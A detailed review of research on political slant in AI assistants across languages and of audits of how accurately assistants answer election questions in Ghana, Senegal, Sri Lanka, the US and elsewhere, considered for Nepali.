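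The critics' own results partly support using the Political Compass Test. Faulborn and colleagues also gave the models statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and the models ranked in a similar order on both questionnaires. The rank correlation was 0.60 for cultural questions and 0.71 for economic ones, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the Political Compass Test exaggerated the left-wing slant of some models, especially GPT-3.5, so it is better for comparing models than for measuring how far left any of them is.

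Some researchers have modified the test. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) uses several paraphrases of each statement, so that no single wording decides the result. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) adapt the statements for Pakistan. They argue that abortion, religious law and same-sex marriage are political issues there too, but concede that the test may not capture Islamic jurisprudence or tribal governance.

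### Results for Nepali and other South Asian languages

The first study devoted to slant in Nepali, *Which Side Are You On?* (Thapa, Rauniyar and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested 16 models with the Political Compass Test. Two native speakers translated the statements and three others checked them. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | Economic score (left to right) | Social score (libertarian to authoritarian) |
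|---|---|---|
| NepBERTa (Nepali only) | 0.38 | 2.41 |
| NepNewsBERT (Nepali only) | 0.00 | 4.72 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.50 | −2.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.63 | −4.87 |
| GPT-4o | −2.38 | −5.03 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | −6.25 | −3.44 |

Most of the commercial models scored as left-wing and libertarian. Thapa and colleagues describe the two o1 models as authoritarian, but these models have negative social scores, which are libertarian on the paper's own scale.

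The small Nepali models scored as mildly to clearly authoritarian, but this result is doubtful. These models cannot write a reply, so they filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement". NepBERTa and two models of other designs got exactly the same scores on both axes, more likely because they gave the same default answers than because they shared an ideology.

The larger models' scores also depend on a weak step. No stance detector existed for Nepali, so Thapa and colleagues translated the replies into English with Google Translate and used a general-purpose English detector. They reviewed the translations by hand but report no comparable check of the detector. Faulborn and colleagues found the same kind of detector unsatisfactory on replies written in English. Its accuracy score roughly doubled, to 0.93 out of 1, after they trained it on examples of the task and discarded uncertain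 cases.

The study of Pakistan covered Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Nadeem and colleagues put the 62 statements to 13 models and again found most of the models left-wing and libertarian. The GPT models stayed on the left but moved from libertarian in English to authoritarian in the Pakistani languages. If that shift is real, a test in English would give the wrong idea of the answers people in Pakistan read in their own languages.

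Part of the shift could be a measurement error. For the statement "An eye for an eye and a tooth for a tooth", Nadeem and colleagues show an Urdu reply that drew on a religious idea of justice but was classified as support for violence. Their account of the results is also inconsistent. They describe Sindhi replies as consistently libertarian and left-wing in one place and as shifting towards the authoritarian right in another. They say on one page that Urdu models with extra training "retain or amplify" the slant, and on the next that these models are more balanced. The general finding that the language of the question affects the answer is more credible than the political position reported for any one language.

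Four of the models also generated roughly 444,000 headlines on 11 subjects, including blasphemy laws, press freedom and the death penalty. The prompts specified which side to support, so the headlines cannot show which side a model prefers, but they do show differences in how the models argue. On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini relied on moral arguments, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek presented it more as a question of policy. GPT-3.5 sorted the headlines into these categories, and people checked a sample of the results.

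*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that includes Nepali, used the Political Compass Test in 33 languages spoken across 50 countries. Its table of scores by language appears to cover only one small DeepSeek model. The model's average in Nepali was −0.20 on a scale from −10 to 10, where negative means left-wing or libertarian. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1.17 to 0.77, so the model had no clear slant. Its average was almost the same in Hindi (−0.16) and lower in English (−1.10), though the English and Nepali intervals overlapped. The lowest average was in Portuguese (−2.49) and the highest was in Zulu (2.62).

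The Nepali score is not good evidence of neutrality. It combines the economic and social axes in one number, so left-wing answers on the economy could cancel out authoritarian answers on social questions. The published formula counts agreement as positive and disagreement as negative, with no stated sign reversal for left-wing statements. Without that reversal, a model that tended to agree more in Zulu, whatever the statement, would look more right-wing in Zulu.

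It is also unclear whether the statements were translated by people or by machine. Nadeem and Seth's team took them from an earlier 50-country study and says human translators produced them, but Lerner and Yvon write that the earlier study used machine translation.

Results from other studies are mixed. Lerner and Yvon cite a study in which models gave similar, typically Western answers in English, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. They also cite *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), in which training that changed a model's political leaning in English also changed it in four other languages. In a third study they describe, which varied language and wording together, the effect of language depended on the question.

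Model size may also matter. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, larger models were more left-wing and libertarian than smaller ones and mostly varied less between languages. A weak slant in a small model is therefore poor evidence of how a large assistant would answer in Nepali.

### Measuring free text: the neutral-point method

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write passages instead of taking the Political Compass Test. The models produced about 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics, including democracy, immigration, nationalism and public transport. They came from nine developers in five countries and were on the market in early 2026. Many were cheaper versions, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none is among the strongest models at the end of the year.

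For every combination of model, language and topic, the researchers requested ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They assembled a different request for each of the 30 passages from interchangeable parts. A typical request was for a news article about climate change, with a focus on mitigation, "supporting environmental policies". In the neutral version, "supporting" became "about", "regarding" or a similar word.

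The researchers then turned each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. A simple statistical model learned from the 20 argued passages which features distinguished the two sides. It then gave each neutral passage a score:

s(x) = 2σ(x·β) − 1

Here x is the embedding of the passage, β is the set of weights learned from the argued passages, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The score therefore runs from −1, for passages that resemble the model's own case against, to 1, for passages that resemble its own case for. The researchers calculated scores with three embedding programs, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. The neutral point is the average score of the ten neutral passages.

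Suppose a model writes an argument for stronger border controls, an argument against them, and a neutral text, in both Hindi and English. If the neutral Hindi text resembles the Hindi argument for stronger controls, but the neutral English text falls halfway between the two English arguments, the model's neutral point differs between the two languages. Researchers can make this comparison without deciding whether border controls are left-wing or right-wing, and without translating the model's text.

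Finally, the researchers worked out how much of the variation in the scores went with language, topic and model. The table groups their results.

| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of systematic variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences between neutral passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic | 88.0% | not counted |

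Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, but systematic variation was only 12 per cent of the total. For an individual user, the wording of a request matters far more than its language.

Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the other 88 per cent of the variation to wording, because the ten neutral passages came from ten different requests. They repeated part of the experiment with randomness in the models' output minimised, and the share hardly changed. But wording effects shared by all the models explained at most 45 per cent of that 88 per cent. The rest could be wording effects specific to each model or errors in the scores, since each axis relied on just 20 argued passages.

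A 7 per cent share could still matter in an election. Differences in wording should largely average out over thousands of conversations, while a shift that affects everyone who asks in one language would not. No experiment has shown that a shift of this size changes votes.

Nearly all the language effect depended on the topic, so there was no general "Hindi slant" or "English slant" to correct. On nationalism, for instance, the average neutral point, measured on the common scale relative to the topic's average, was 0.34 in Hindi, towards the case for national identity, and −0.46 in English, towards the case against. On democracy, it was 0.52 in English and 0.04 in Hindi. The largest gap between two languages was also on democracy, where Arabic and Japanese were 1.67 apart.

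Switching to another assistant might not help much, because the language of the question changed the answers in similar ways across models. The average pattern across ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. The effect was weakest in Gemini 3 Flash, where language explained 5.0 per cent of the variation, and strongest in Solar Pro 3, a South Korean model, where it explained 12.6 per cent.

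### How far the finding applies to Nepali

Amayuelas and colleagues did not test Nepali or Maithili. Hindi, the only South Asian language in the experiment, is related to both but is a poor basis for guessing their results. Its pattern most resembled that of Swahili, an unrelated East African language, with a correlation of 0.50. The researchers also compared the neutral points with national attitudes in the World Values Survey and found no clear match, though 16 languages are too few to rule one out.

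The study's main weakness is its translation of the prompts. A single model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated each phrase once, and every model received the same translations. If the Hindi word for "regarding" sounded slightly approving, it could have moved all 11 models in the same direction, so the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems.

The researchers checked the 1,770 translated phrases with models from other developers. A judge model gave 89 per cent of the phrases its top mark for equivalence. It also flagged 29 of the 225 words that set the side of the argument as possibly leaning the wrong way. Human reviewers had not finished checking the flagged phrases when the paper came out.

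Another of their checks gives some reassurance that translation doesn't explain the whole language effect. Replacing one neutral word with another in the same language moved the neutral point by 0.16, while changing the language moved it by 0.28 and changing the model by 0.09. Translation would have to move the neutral point considerably more than an ordinary choice of synonym does to explain the whole effect. A second, independent translation would settle whether it does.

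The method also has a limit that better translation wouldn't remove, because the model writes the arguments that define the axis, and those arguments may differ between languages. If a model argues weakly against a policy in one language, its neutral text could score differently in that language even though the content is the same. The scores show that the relation between a model's neutral and partisan texts varies between languages, but they don't establish that Hindi readers get more nationalist information than English readers.

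People rated the passages only in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. Their ratings of individual passages correlated with the computer's scores at 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two human raters. The correlation was higher for topic averages, at 0.51 to 0.77. The study is therefore more reliable on broad patterns than on one model's treatment of one topic in one language.

The researchers also used Gemini 3 Flash to compare pairs of passages for and against the same position, following Anthropic's published procedure. Gemini rated 14.5 per cent of the pairs uneven, nearly always because the model being tested had given more help to the side in favour. In every model, uneven pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change. GPT-5.4 mini rated only about 3 per cent of a subset of the pairs uneven, so the overall rate depends heavily on which model is the judge.

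The models also refused to write against a position nearly three times as often as they refused to write for one. They declined only 790 requests, so someone looking for arguments against a policy was a little more likely to be refused. GPT-5.4 mini accounted for almost half of the refusals.

### What a left-right axis can show in Nepal

Left and right are of limited use for describing Nepal's parties. The UML and the party led by Dahal both call themselves communist, and the Nepali Congress describes itself as democratic socialist. The constitution also commits the country to socialism. One of the 62 statements is the Marxist slogan "from each according to his ability, to each according to his need", and a model's agreement with it does not favor any of these parties over the others. The parties have also governed in coalition with one another, so a party's place on the economic scale is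 a poor guide to its allies.

The RSP is even harder to place, because it campaigned mainly against corruption and the established parties. A voter could not tell from a left-wing economic score whether an assistant favours the RSP or the UML. The test omits some of Nepal's main disputes, including whether to restore the monarchy, how much power the provinces should have, and how to deal with the leaders who lost office in 2025. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not cover the full range of ideologies in Nepali society.

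Translation can also turn a statement into a different political question. One statement is that "our race" has many superior qualities. The Nepali version uses the word *jāti*, which in Nepal commonly means a caste or ethnic group. A reply in Nepali may therefore be about caste and the country's ethnic politics, while a reply in English is about racism in general, yet both count towards the same social score.

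The political meaning of an answer can also change with the government, even though the model's score on the Political Compass Test would stay the same. In September 2025, agreeing that people should question all authority might have sounded sympathetic to the protesters and hostile to Oli. By the end of 2026, Shah's government was in power, and the same answer could sound helpful to Oli's party.

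The neutral-point method would avoid some of these problems, because researchers could choose Nepali topics such as federalism or the monarchy. But it would still measure slant on issues, so it could miss slant about politicians. A model could be balanced on federalism and still describe Shah as a reformer and Oli as a relic.

### Slant towards a party

A few recent experiments study parties directly. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen (2026) had models vote on 2,701 parliamentary motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, then compared the results with how parties had voted. The comparison shows which party a model most often agrees with on questions that the country's own politicians had to decide. Chen also examines bias towards named political actors, because a model might judge the same proposal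 differently when it comes from another party.

The method would be hard to copy in Nepal. Parliament often decides by voice vote, which leaves no count by party, and the present cabinet has set much of its policy by ordinance. An assistant could also agree with a party's votes without describing the party favourably.

*Beyond Western Politics* (2025) tested how six models associate parties with positive and negative qualities. Across 5,280 responses, the rate of partisan bias was above 91 per cent for every model. The models treated parties very differently, and some made associations that could be defamatory. Neutral, natural-sounding questions produced more bias than questions designed to provoke it, so tests that rely on provocative prompts may miss bias that ordinary users see. But because the study's measure classified nearly every response as biased, it is a poor guide to how serious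 the problem is.

Lerner and Yvon instead measured how well models predict the words that parties use. Their measures are based on perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a model to predict. They tested ten models on party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. In most of the languages, some parties' texts were significantly harder for the models to predict than others.

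For ten languages, none of them South Asian, the researchers could rank families of parties. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means equal treatment, social democratic parties scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. The pattern was much the same in models with and without chatbot training, so it probably comes from the models' initial training text.

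Neither a party's place on the left-right scale nor its size fully explained the results. In the European Parliament data, the large centre-left and centre-right groups did well, while the Greens and the liberals did worse. Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a smaller Eurosceptic group on the right, did about as well as the two large groups.

A model could predict a party's manifesto well and still criticise it, so poor prediction of a party's language is not evidence of hostility. However, across the eight groupings in the European Parliament, models tended to translate speeches less well when the wording was harder for them to predict. A party whose language is unfamiliar to a model might therefore get a less accurate translation or summary, even if the model has no negative associations with it.

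In Nepal, this could affect the RSP, for which far less text exists than for the older parties, or small parties in Madhesh that campaign in Maithili. But the RSP has had heavy coverage since its victory, so a model trained on recent news may handle its language well. No published experiment appears to have tested this, or to have asked an assistant the same questions about Nepal's main parties in both Nepali and English and compared how it treated the parties.

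## Election audits: how public assistants did in Ghana, Senegal, Sri Lanka and elsewhere

Election audits are closer to how voters use assistants than the experiments on slant are. Researchers ask a public assistant questions that a voter might ask before an election, then grade the answers. They have done this in several countries where many people speak low-resource languages, but apparently never in Nepali.

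### How an audit works

Researchers start an audit by drawing up a list of questions. *Bots on Ballots*, Democracy Reporting International's audit for Ghana's 2024 general election, used 11. Some had one short answer, such as the date of the vote or the polling hours. Others were about procedure, such as what a citizen can do if she cannot reach a polling station (in Ghana, appoint a proxy). One was whether there would be a second round, which nobody could know in advance. A good reply would have explained that a second round follows if no presidential candidate wins more than half the votes.

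The researchers then translate the list, ask each assistant every question in each language, and save the replies. In most audits, they ask each question only once, although an assistant may answer it differently a minute later.

Auditors grade replies by comparing them with what the electoral authority has published. Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design?*, an audit of Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, used the grades "correct", "partially correct", "false/misleading" and, for refusals, "no information". Refusals have their own grade because the organisation considers a refusal better than a wrong answer. This affects the rankings, because an assistant that refused every question would have the lowest share of both correct and false answers. Refusals can also depend on the language of the question, as *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports for Microsoft's Copilot in 2024.

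Incomplete answers are harder to grade. A reply that explains how to register but omits the deadline might pass in one audit and fail in another. The Ghana scale had two middle grades that overlap, "partially correct or incomplete" and "correct but incomplete". The published results have only one category for partly correct replies, and it is unclear how answers with the second grade were counted.

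The audits also differ in how replies were graded. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, an early American test, expert raters scored the replies, and a reply counted as inaccurate if most of them thought so. In Sri Lanka, Democracy Reporting International worked with staff of a local partner, Factum, but does not report checking whether two people would give the same grade. For all these reasons, the gap between a score of 70 per cent in one audit and 50 per cent in another may be due more to differences between the audits than to differences between the assistants.

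### Ghana: from 82 per cent to zero

Democracy Reporting International and its Ghanaian partner, DAI-Africa, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini between 11 and 17 November 2024, about three weeks before Ghana's election. They asked each question in English and in Akan, Dagbani, Ewe and Ga, the local languages with the most speakers. Of the 220 replies, 24 per cent were correct, 11 per cent partly correct and 46 per cent wrong. The other 19 per cent were refusals, nearly all from Gemini.

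ChatGPT answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly in English, 18 per cent in Akan and none in Ga. Claude did better in Akan and Dagbani, with 82 per cent correct in each, than in English, with 55 per cent. It answered 36 per cent correctly in Ewe and none in Ga. Copilot also scored 55 per cent in English but did badly in the local languages. Its overall score was 20 per cent (the report's summary gives 24, but only 20 fits the total).

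The number of speakers does not explain Claude's results. Dagbani and Ewe have similar numbers of speakers in Ghana (16.6 and 13.9 per cent of the population), yet Claude's scores in the two languages were 45 points apart. Democracy Reporting International offers no explanation.

The assistants did better on dates and polling hours than on registration or run-offs, where their answers often went off topic. The auditors also criticized the fluency and coherence of some replies, especially in Ga and Ewe, so a score of zero in Ga does not necessarily mean that the model lacked the facts. ChatGPT and Copilot still tended to give long, confident answers, and the assistants almost never linked to a source in a local language that voters could use to check what they were told.

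### What eleven questions can show

With 11 questions per language, each question is worth about nine percentage points. Claude answered nine questions correctly in Akan (82 per cent) and six in English (55 per cent), a difference of three questions.

The zeros in Ga need the same care. Suppose that an assistant can correctly answer a share p of all the questions a voter might ask in Ga, and that the 11 questions are a random draw from these. The chance that it gets every one of them wrong is

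(1 − p)¹¹

An assistant with no correct answers out of 11 could still have a true accuracy of up to about 28 per cent. If its true accuracy were 10 per cent, it would have a 31 per cent chance of getting all 11 questions wrong, so a score of zero would be unremarkable. At 20 per cent accuracy, the chance is still 9 per cent. It falls to 2.5 per cent, the usual cut-off for the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, when accuracy is 28.5 per cent.

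Claude's true accuracy could be anywhere from 48 to 98 per cent in Akan and from 23 to 83 per cent in English, so the audit doesn't establish that Claude was better in Akan. ChatGPT gave eight correct answers in English but only two in Akan, a difference that is harder to explain by chance.

ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot were each asked the same 11 questions in Ga, and none gave a correct answer. Together, these 33 failed attempts are stronger evidence against using an assistant in Ga than one assistant's score of zero. If the attempts were independent, they would lower the upper limit on accuracy to about 11 per cent, but they were not fully independent because the questions were the same. An assistant that was right 5 per cent or even 25 per cent of the time would still be of no use to a voter. Ranking languages or assistants would require distinguishing between such rates, which takes far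 more questions.

### Senegal: bad answers in both languages

The difference between languages was much smaller in Senegal. For *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions*, the pan-African civic group AfricTivistes and Democracy Reporting International asked five chatbots (Claude, Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o and the smaller ChatGPT-4o mini) 14 questions about the legislative election of 17 November 2024. Replies were partly or wholly wrong 47 per cent of the time in Wolof, the country's most widely spoken language, and 41 per cent of the time in French, the language of government. With 70 replies in each language, that is a difference of only four replies, 33 against 29.

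French is a high-resource language, so a lack of French text cannot have been the main problem. The main problem may have been how recently the election was called. President Bassirou Diomaye Faye had dissolved parliament only that September, so a model could not have learned much about the vote in training. AfricTivistes found that none of the chatbots incorporated recent political developments. Nepal's early election of March 2026 would have posed the same problem.

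Copilot gave the most correct replies, at 32 per cent, but tied with ChatGPT-4o for the most wrong ones, at 36 per cent each. Gemini declined to answer 93 per cent of the questions.

AfricTivistes' accounts differ on when the test took place. The earliest, *AI in Elections and the challenge to information integrity* (2025), came out on 22 April 2025 and dates the test to October 2024. Two later ones, *AI and Elections* (2025), from June, and *Bots Do Lie* (2025), date it to April 2025. October 2024 is much more likely. In its presentation of the results, the group says it asked the questions "ahead of" the election, and a test in April 2025 would have left at most three weeks to run it, grade 140 replies and publish. Gemini's behaviour is weaker evidence for October 2024. It refused most questions in Ghana in November 2024 and answered every one in Sri Lanka in April 2025, but Google may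 apply different rules in different countries.

### Why Sinhala did not trail English in Sri Lanka

The Sri Lankan audit is the most useful of the three for Nepal, since it covers a nearby country and two South Asian languages. Between 4 and 7 April 2025, the researchers put 18 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Sixteen questions were about the electoral process and two asked which party to vote for. For each language, the table shows the grades for the 64 replies about the process.

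| Grade | Sinhala | English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 (71.9%) | 44 (68.8%) | 41 (64.1%) |
| Partly correct | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| False or misleading | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Declined | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The report's summary gives slightly different percentages, 71.8 for Sinhala and 68.1 for English, but the figures in the table are consistent with the number of replies.

Sinhala came first, which is surprising because it has far less text online than English. Refusals explain much of its lead. Sinhala led English by two replies, and ChatGPT declined two questions in English and none in Sinhala. Among the questions the assistants tried to answer, 71 per cent of the English replies and 72 per cent of the Sinhala replies were correct.

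With so few replies, English may have been well ahead of Sinhala even though the results don't show it. If each reply counts as an independent trial, the results are compatible with anything from a Sinhala lead of about 19 points to an English lead of about 13. They make a collapse like ChatGPT's in Ghana very unlikely, but they can't rule out a moderate disadvantage for Sinhala.

Retrieval explains this better than luck does. The assistants answered questions about the structure of the electoral system well, drawing on Wikipedia and other websites. When an assistant works from the same page whatever the language of the question, the language mainly affects how well it writes the reply. Missing pages also hurt answers in every language, including English. The Election Commission's website had no current list of candidates at the time, and all four assistants gave wrong or outdated answers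 about the main candidates, with names from the 2024 presidential and parliamentary elections.

Sinhala is also an official language, so an assistant answering in Sinhala can draw directly on official texts. In Ghana the state publishes mainly in English, so an assistant answering in Ga has to translate. This would explain ChatGPT's results in Ghana, but not Claude's high score in Akan, or why Tamil came last in Sri Lanka, where it is also an official language.

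Tamil's weaker results are hard to explain by the amount of text alone. Tamil has several times as many speakers as Sinhala and much more text online, but most of that text comes from India and has nothing to do with Sri Lankan elections. Part of Tamil's deficit came from a single mistake, which accounted for four of its nine partly correct replies. When asked how to register, all four assistants told Tamil speakers that they could do so at a regional office, which was not possible for this election.

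The languages differ by only a few replies, so uneven grading could also account for the difference. Still, the result is plausible given the assistants' use of search and the state's use of Sinhala. Nepali is in a similar position because it is the main language of government and much of the press. Maithili speakers are in a position closer to that of Ga or Ewe speakers, because they get official information about national elections mostly in another language.

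### Newer assistants and better-covered elections

Companies have since replaced all the models in these audits, and the newer ones are more accurate. In the Proof News test, about half the replies were inaccurate, and Meta's Llama 2 described a nonexistent way for Californians to vote by text message. Democracy Reporting International tested chatbots before the 2024 European Parliament elections and found made-up election dates. Such crude mistakes have become rare in English.

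The most careful recent audit is de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. In June 2026 they tested six assistants on voting in ten US states, with 15 ordinary questions and five misleading ones per state, each in English and Spanish. They wrote complete reference answers from official sources before grading. For the ordinary questions, a language model flagged possible errors and seven analysts decided the grades. The analysts also compared the replies side by side where the English and Spanish grades differed most, a check the Sri Lankan audit lacked.

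A reply got the top grade if it was accurate, current and complete enough for a voter to act on. In English, 71 per cent of replies to the ordinary questions got that grade, compared with 55 per cent in Spanish. All six assistants did worse in Spanish, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.5 fell from 89 to 82 per cent, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61 to 38. The choice of assistant mattered more than the choice of language, since GPT-5.5 in Spanish beat four of the other five assistants in English.

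The 16-point gap between English and Spanish, one of the world's best-resourced languages, suggests that plentiful text in a language is not enough when the local rules are written mostly in another. Nearly two-thirds of the drop came from incomplete or unclear replies, though the Spanish replies were no shorter than the English ones. When asked whether people in a particular state could vote by mail, the assistants replied completely and correctly 77 per cent of the time in English and 42 per cent in Spanish. Omission was also the most common fault in the Nepali health study.

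Outright errors were less common, with outdated or false information in 12 per cent of the English replies and 18 per cent of the Spanish ones. The assistants did worst on questions about rules that had changed. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that a postal ballot can't be disqualified just because the date on the envelope is wrong or missing, but all six assistants still gave the old rule in at least one language. In Arizona, voters have five calendar days after the election to confirm a disputed signature, but every assistant except Gemini said five business days, so a voter who believed them could turn up after the deadline.

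Replies without links were much worse than the rest, probably because the assistant had not searched. Only a third of them were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. A Nepali voter who asks about voting rules and gets an answer without links has good reason to distrust it, although no one has measured whether such answers are also worse in Nepali.

The misleading questions repeated false or contested claims, for instance about voting machines or votes by non-citizens. The assistants rejected the claim in 91 per cent of their English replies and 89 per cent of their Spanish ones. A language model graded these replies, and analysts checked a 5 per cent sample. The assistants were best at rebutting specific stories about past fraud, and weaker on general worries. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North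 Carolina. de la Fuente and colleagues attribute the difference to press coverage and fact-checks, which are plentiful for famous false claims and scarce for vague or local ones. In Nepal, such coverage and fact-checks are scarce for most claims, so assistants may reject far fewer than 91 per cent of misleading claims there.

The audit's choice of states makes the assistants look worse than they usually are, because those states had recent legal changes or disputes over elections. The researchers also asked each question once and reached five of the six assistants through a programming interface, which may lack the election safeguards built into the public apps. Either of these choices could have made the assistants look better or worse.

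Other American tests in 2026 found that assistants had more trouble with candidates than with rules. States United's *AI and Elections* collected nearly 1,000 replies from the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI search to basic questions in six swing states. According to CyberScoop, errors fell to zero in the 2026 round, but 88.9 per cent of ChatGPT's candidate lists were incomplete. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test that used addresses in every US county. Across more than 3,000 guides, six chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48 per cent of the time. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

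The error rate also depends heavily on what the testers ask and count. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That is three times the rate of outdated and inaccurate replies that de la Fuente and colleagues found in English when they tested assistants from several of the same companies.

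If assistants can't reliably list the candidates for an American county, where the ballots are public and the press is large, they are unlikely to do it for a constituency in Karnali, Nepal. But a single national commission runs Nepal's elections, so an assistant has to find only one set of voting rules, rather than one for each state as in the US.

### Which party to vote for

In the Sri Lanka audit, both political questions asked which party to support, one from a user worried about workers' rights and the other from a user worried about the rights of sexual minorities. A reply counted as unbiased if it gave an overview of different parties or avoided discussing them, and as biased if it noticeably favoured or opposed some of them.

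Four assistants each answered two questions in each language. Of the eight replies per language, four were partisan in English, three in Tamil (37.5 per cent) and one in Sinhala. English had the highest rate of bias in Democracy Reporting International's figures, although its web summary gives Tamil the highest rate. These samples are too small to rank the languages.

In Tamil, partisan replies from ChatGPT and Copilot favoured National People's Power, the governing alliance, and its main member, the JVP. In English, DeepSeek listed parties that a voter concerned about minority rights should avoid. Copilot was partisan in four of its six replies across the three languages, mostly because it explained the positions of the large parties and left out smaller ones that still mattered. Gemini had a perfect score, but only by telling users that parties have different policies and that they should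 read them, which would have taught a voter very little.

Naming a party is arguably not always bias when the user has asked for one. Voting advice websites routinely match people to parties using a published method. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) therefore tested whether assistants make the match correctly. Its researchers took questions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice site, and wrote five sets of beliefs, each identical to the positions of one party in the 2026 parliamentary election (Simon, *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*). They gave each set to ChatGPT and Gemini, asking ten times for a recommendation and ten times for percentage matches.

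Both assistants often picked the wrong party, and the same request could produce quite different percentages between runs. They usually recognised the profile of Fidesz, the governing party, but often misclassified that of Tisza, the opposition party, which later won a two-thirds majority. Both also tended to say they could not tell anyone how to vote, then ranked the parties anyway. In an earlier, shorter report, Liberties found that Gemini openly recommended Fidesz to a user with Fidesz's views.

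Tisza became a major party only in 2024, while Fidesz had governed since 2010, so the models had probably learned much more about Fidesz. Tisza may also have had less distinctive positions and so been harder to recognise, and Simon does not separate the two explanations. If the models erred because they knew less about Tisza, an assistant could also steer natural supporters of Nepal's RSP, another young party, towards the Congress or the UML. Simon does not suggest that the errors changed the Hungarian result, which was lopsided.

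Dutch evidence points to a similar problem for small parties. Before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, according to Euronews (2025). The chatbots neglected the middle ground and made Dutch politics look more polarised than it is. In the authority's follow-up for the municipal elections of March 2026, the chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters*. The chatbots had less information about local parties even though Dutch is a well-resourced language with a strong press, so small parties in Madhesh could fare worse.

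### No audit in Nepali

There appears to be no published election audit of assistants in Nepali or in Bangla, which has well over 200 million speakers. The audits in African languages all seem to date from 2024. Auditors have therefore tested the newest models' election answers mainly in English and a few other large languages.

During Nepal's 2026 election, from 17 January to 12 March, UNDP (2026), the United Nations' development agency, collected and classified social media posts about the election with the help of Nepali keywords. It did not record what ChatGPT or Gemini told voters who asked about the election. A test today would not recover the answers that Nepalis read before they voted, because assistants' replies vary from one day to the next and companies have since changed the models.

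## Citation studies: which sources assistants find and cite

When an assistant searches before it answers, its reply depends on the pages it finds. Election audits mostly grade the reply, while citation studies also record those pages, which can help show whether an assistant misread a good source or never reached one. The most useful citation study for Nepal includes Hindi, which uses the same script as Nepali.

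### Same-day news in six languages

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six assistants on news that was only hours old. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 stories from each of six BBC services, which publish in English (for the US and Canada), Arabic, French (for Africa), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write each service's stories rather than translating them from English. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, turned each day's stories into 25 multiple-choice questions per language, each with five options. All six assistants answered the resulting 2,100 questions with search switched on.

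The questions were about details such as the time and place of a car crash in the Indian city of Kanpur. None of the models could have learned these in training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Assistant | English | Hindi | All six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 90.0 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 86.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 82.0 | 90.4 |
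| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 75.4 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 54.6 | 69.0 |
| Average | 91.3 | 79.3 | 88.1 |

Every assistant did worst in Hindi. The averages for the other five languages were all between 88.9 and 91.3 per cent, so the use of a language other than English doesn't explain the gap by itself. Each assistant answered 350 questions per language, compared with 11 in the Ghana audit, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Subject matter explains some of it, because BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, which the assistants did worse on in every language. But scores were still lower in Hindi when Suzgun and colleagues compared only questions about education.

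Real users would probably see more errors than the table suggests, because their questions don't come with five answers to choose from. When the researchers repeated the test without options on a single day in April, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 70 per cent. Graders also find more faults when they assess more than accuracy. In a study described in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 replies in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them.

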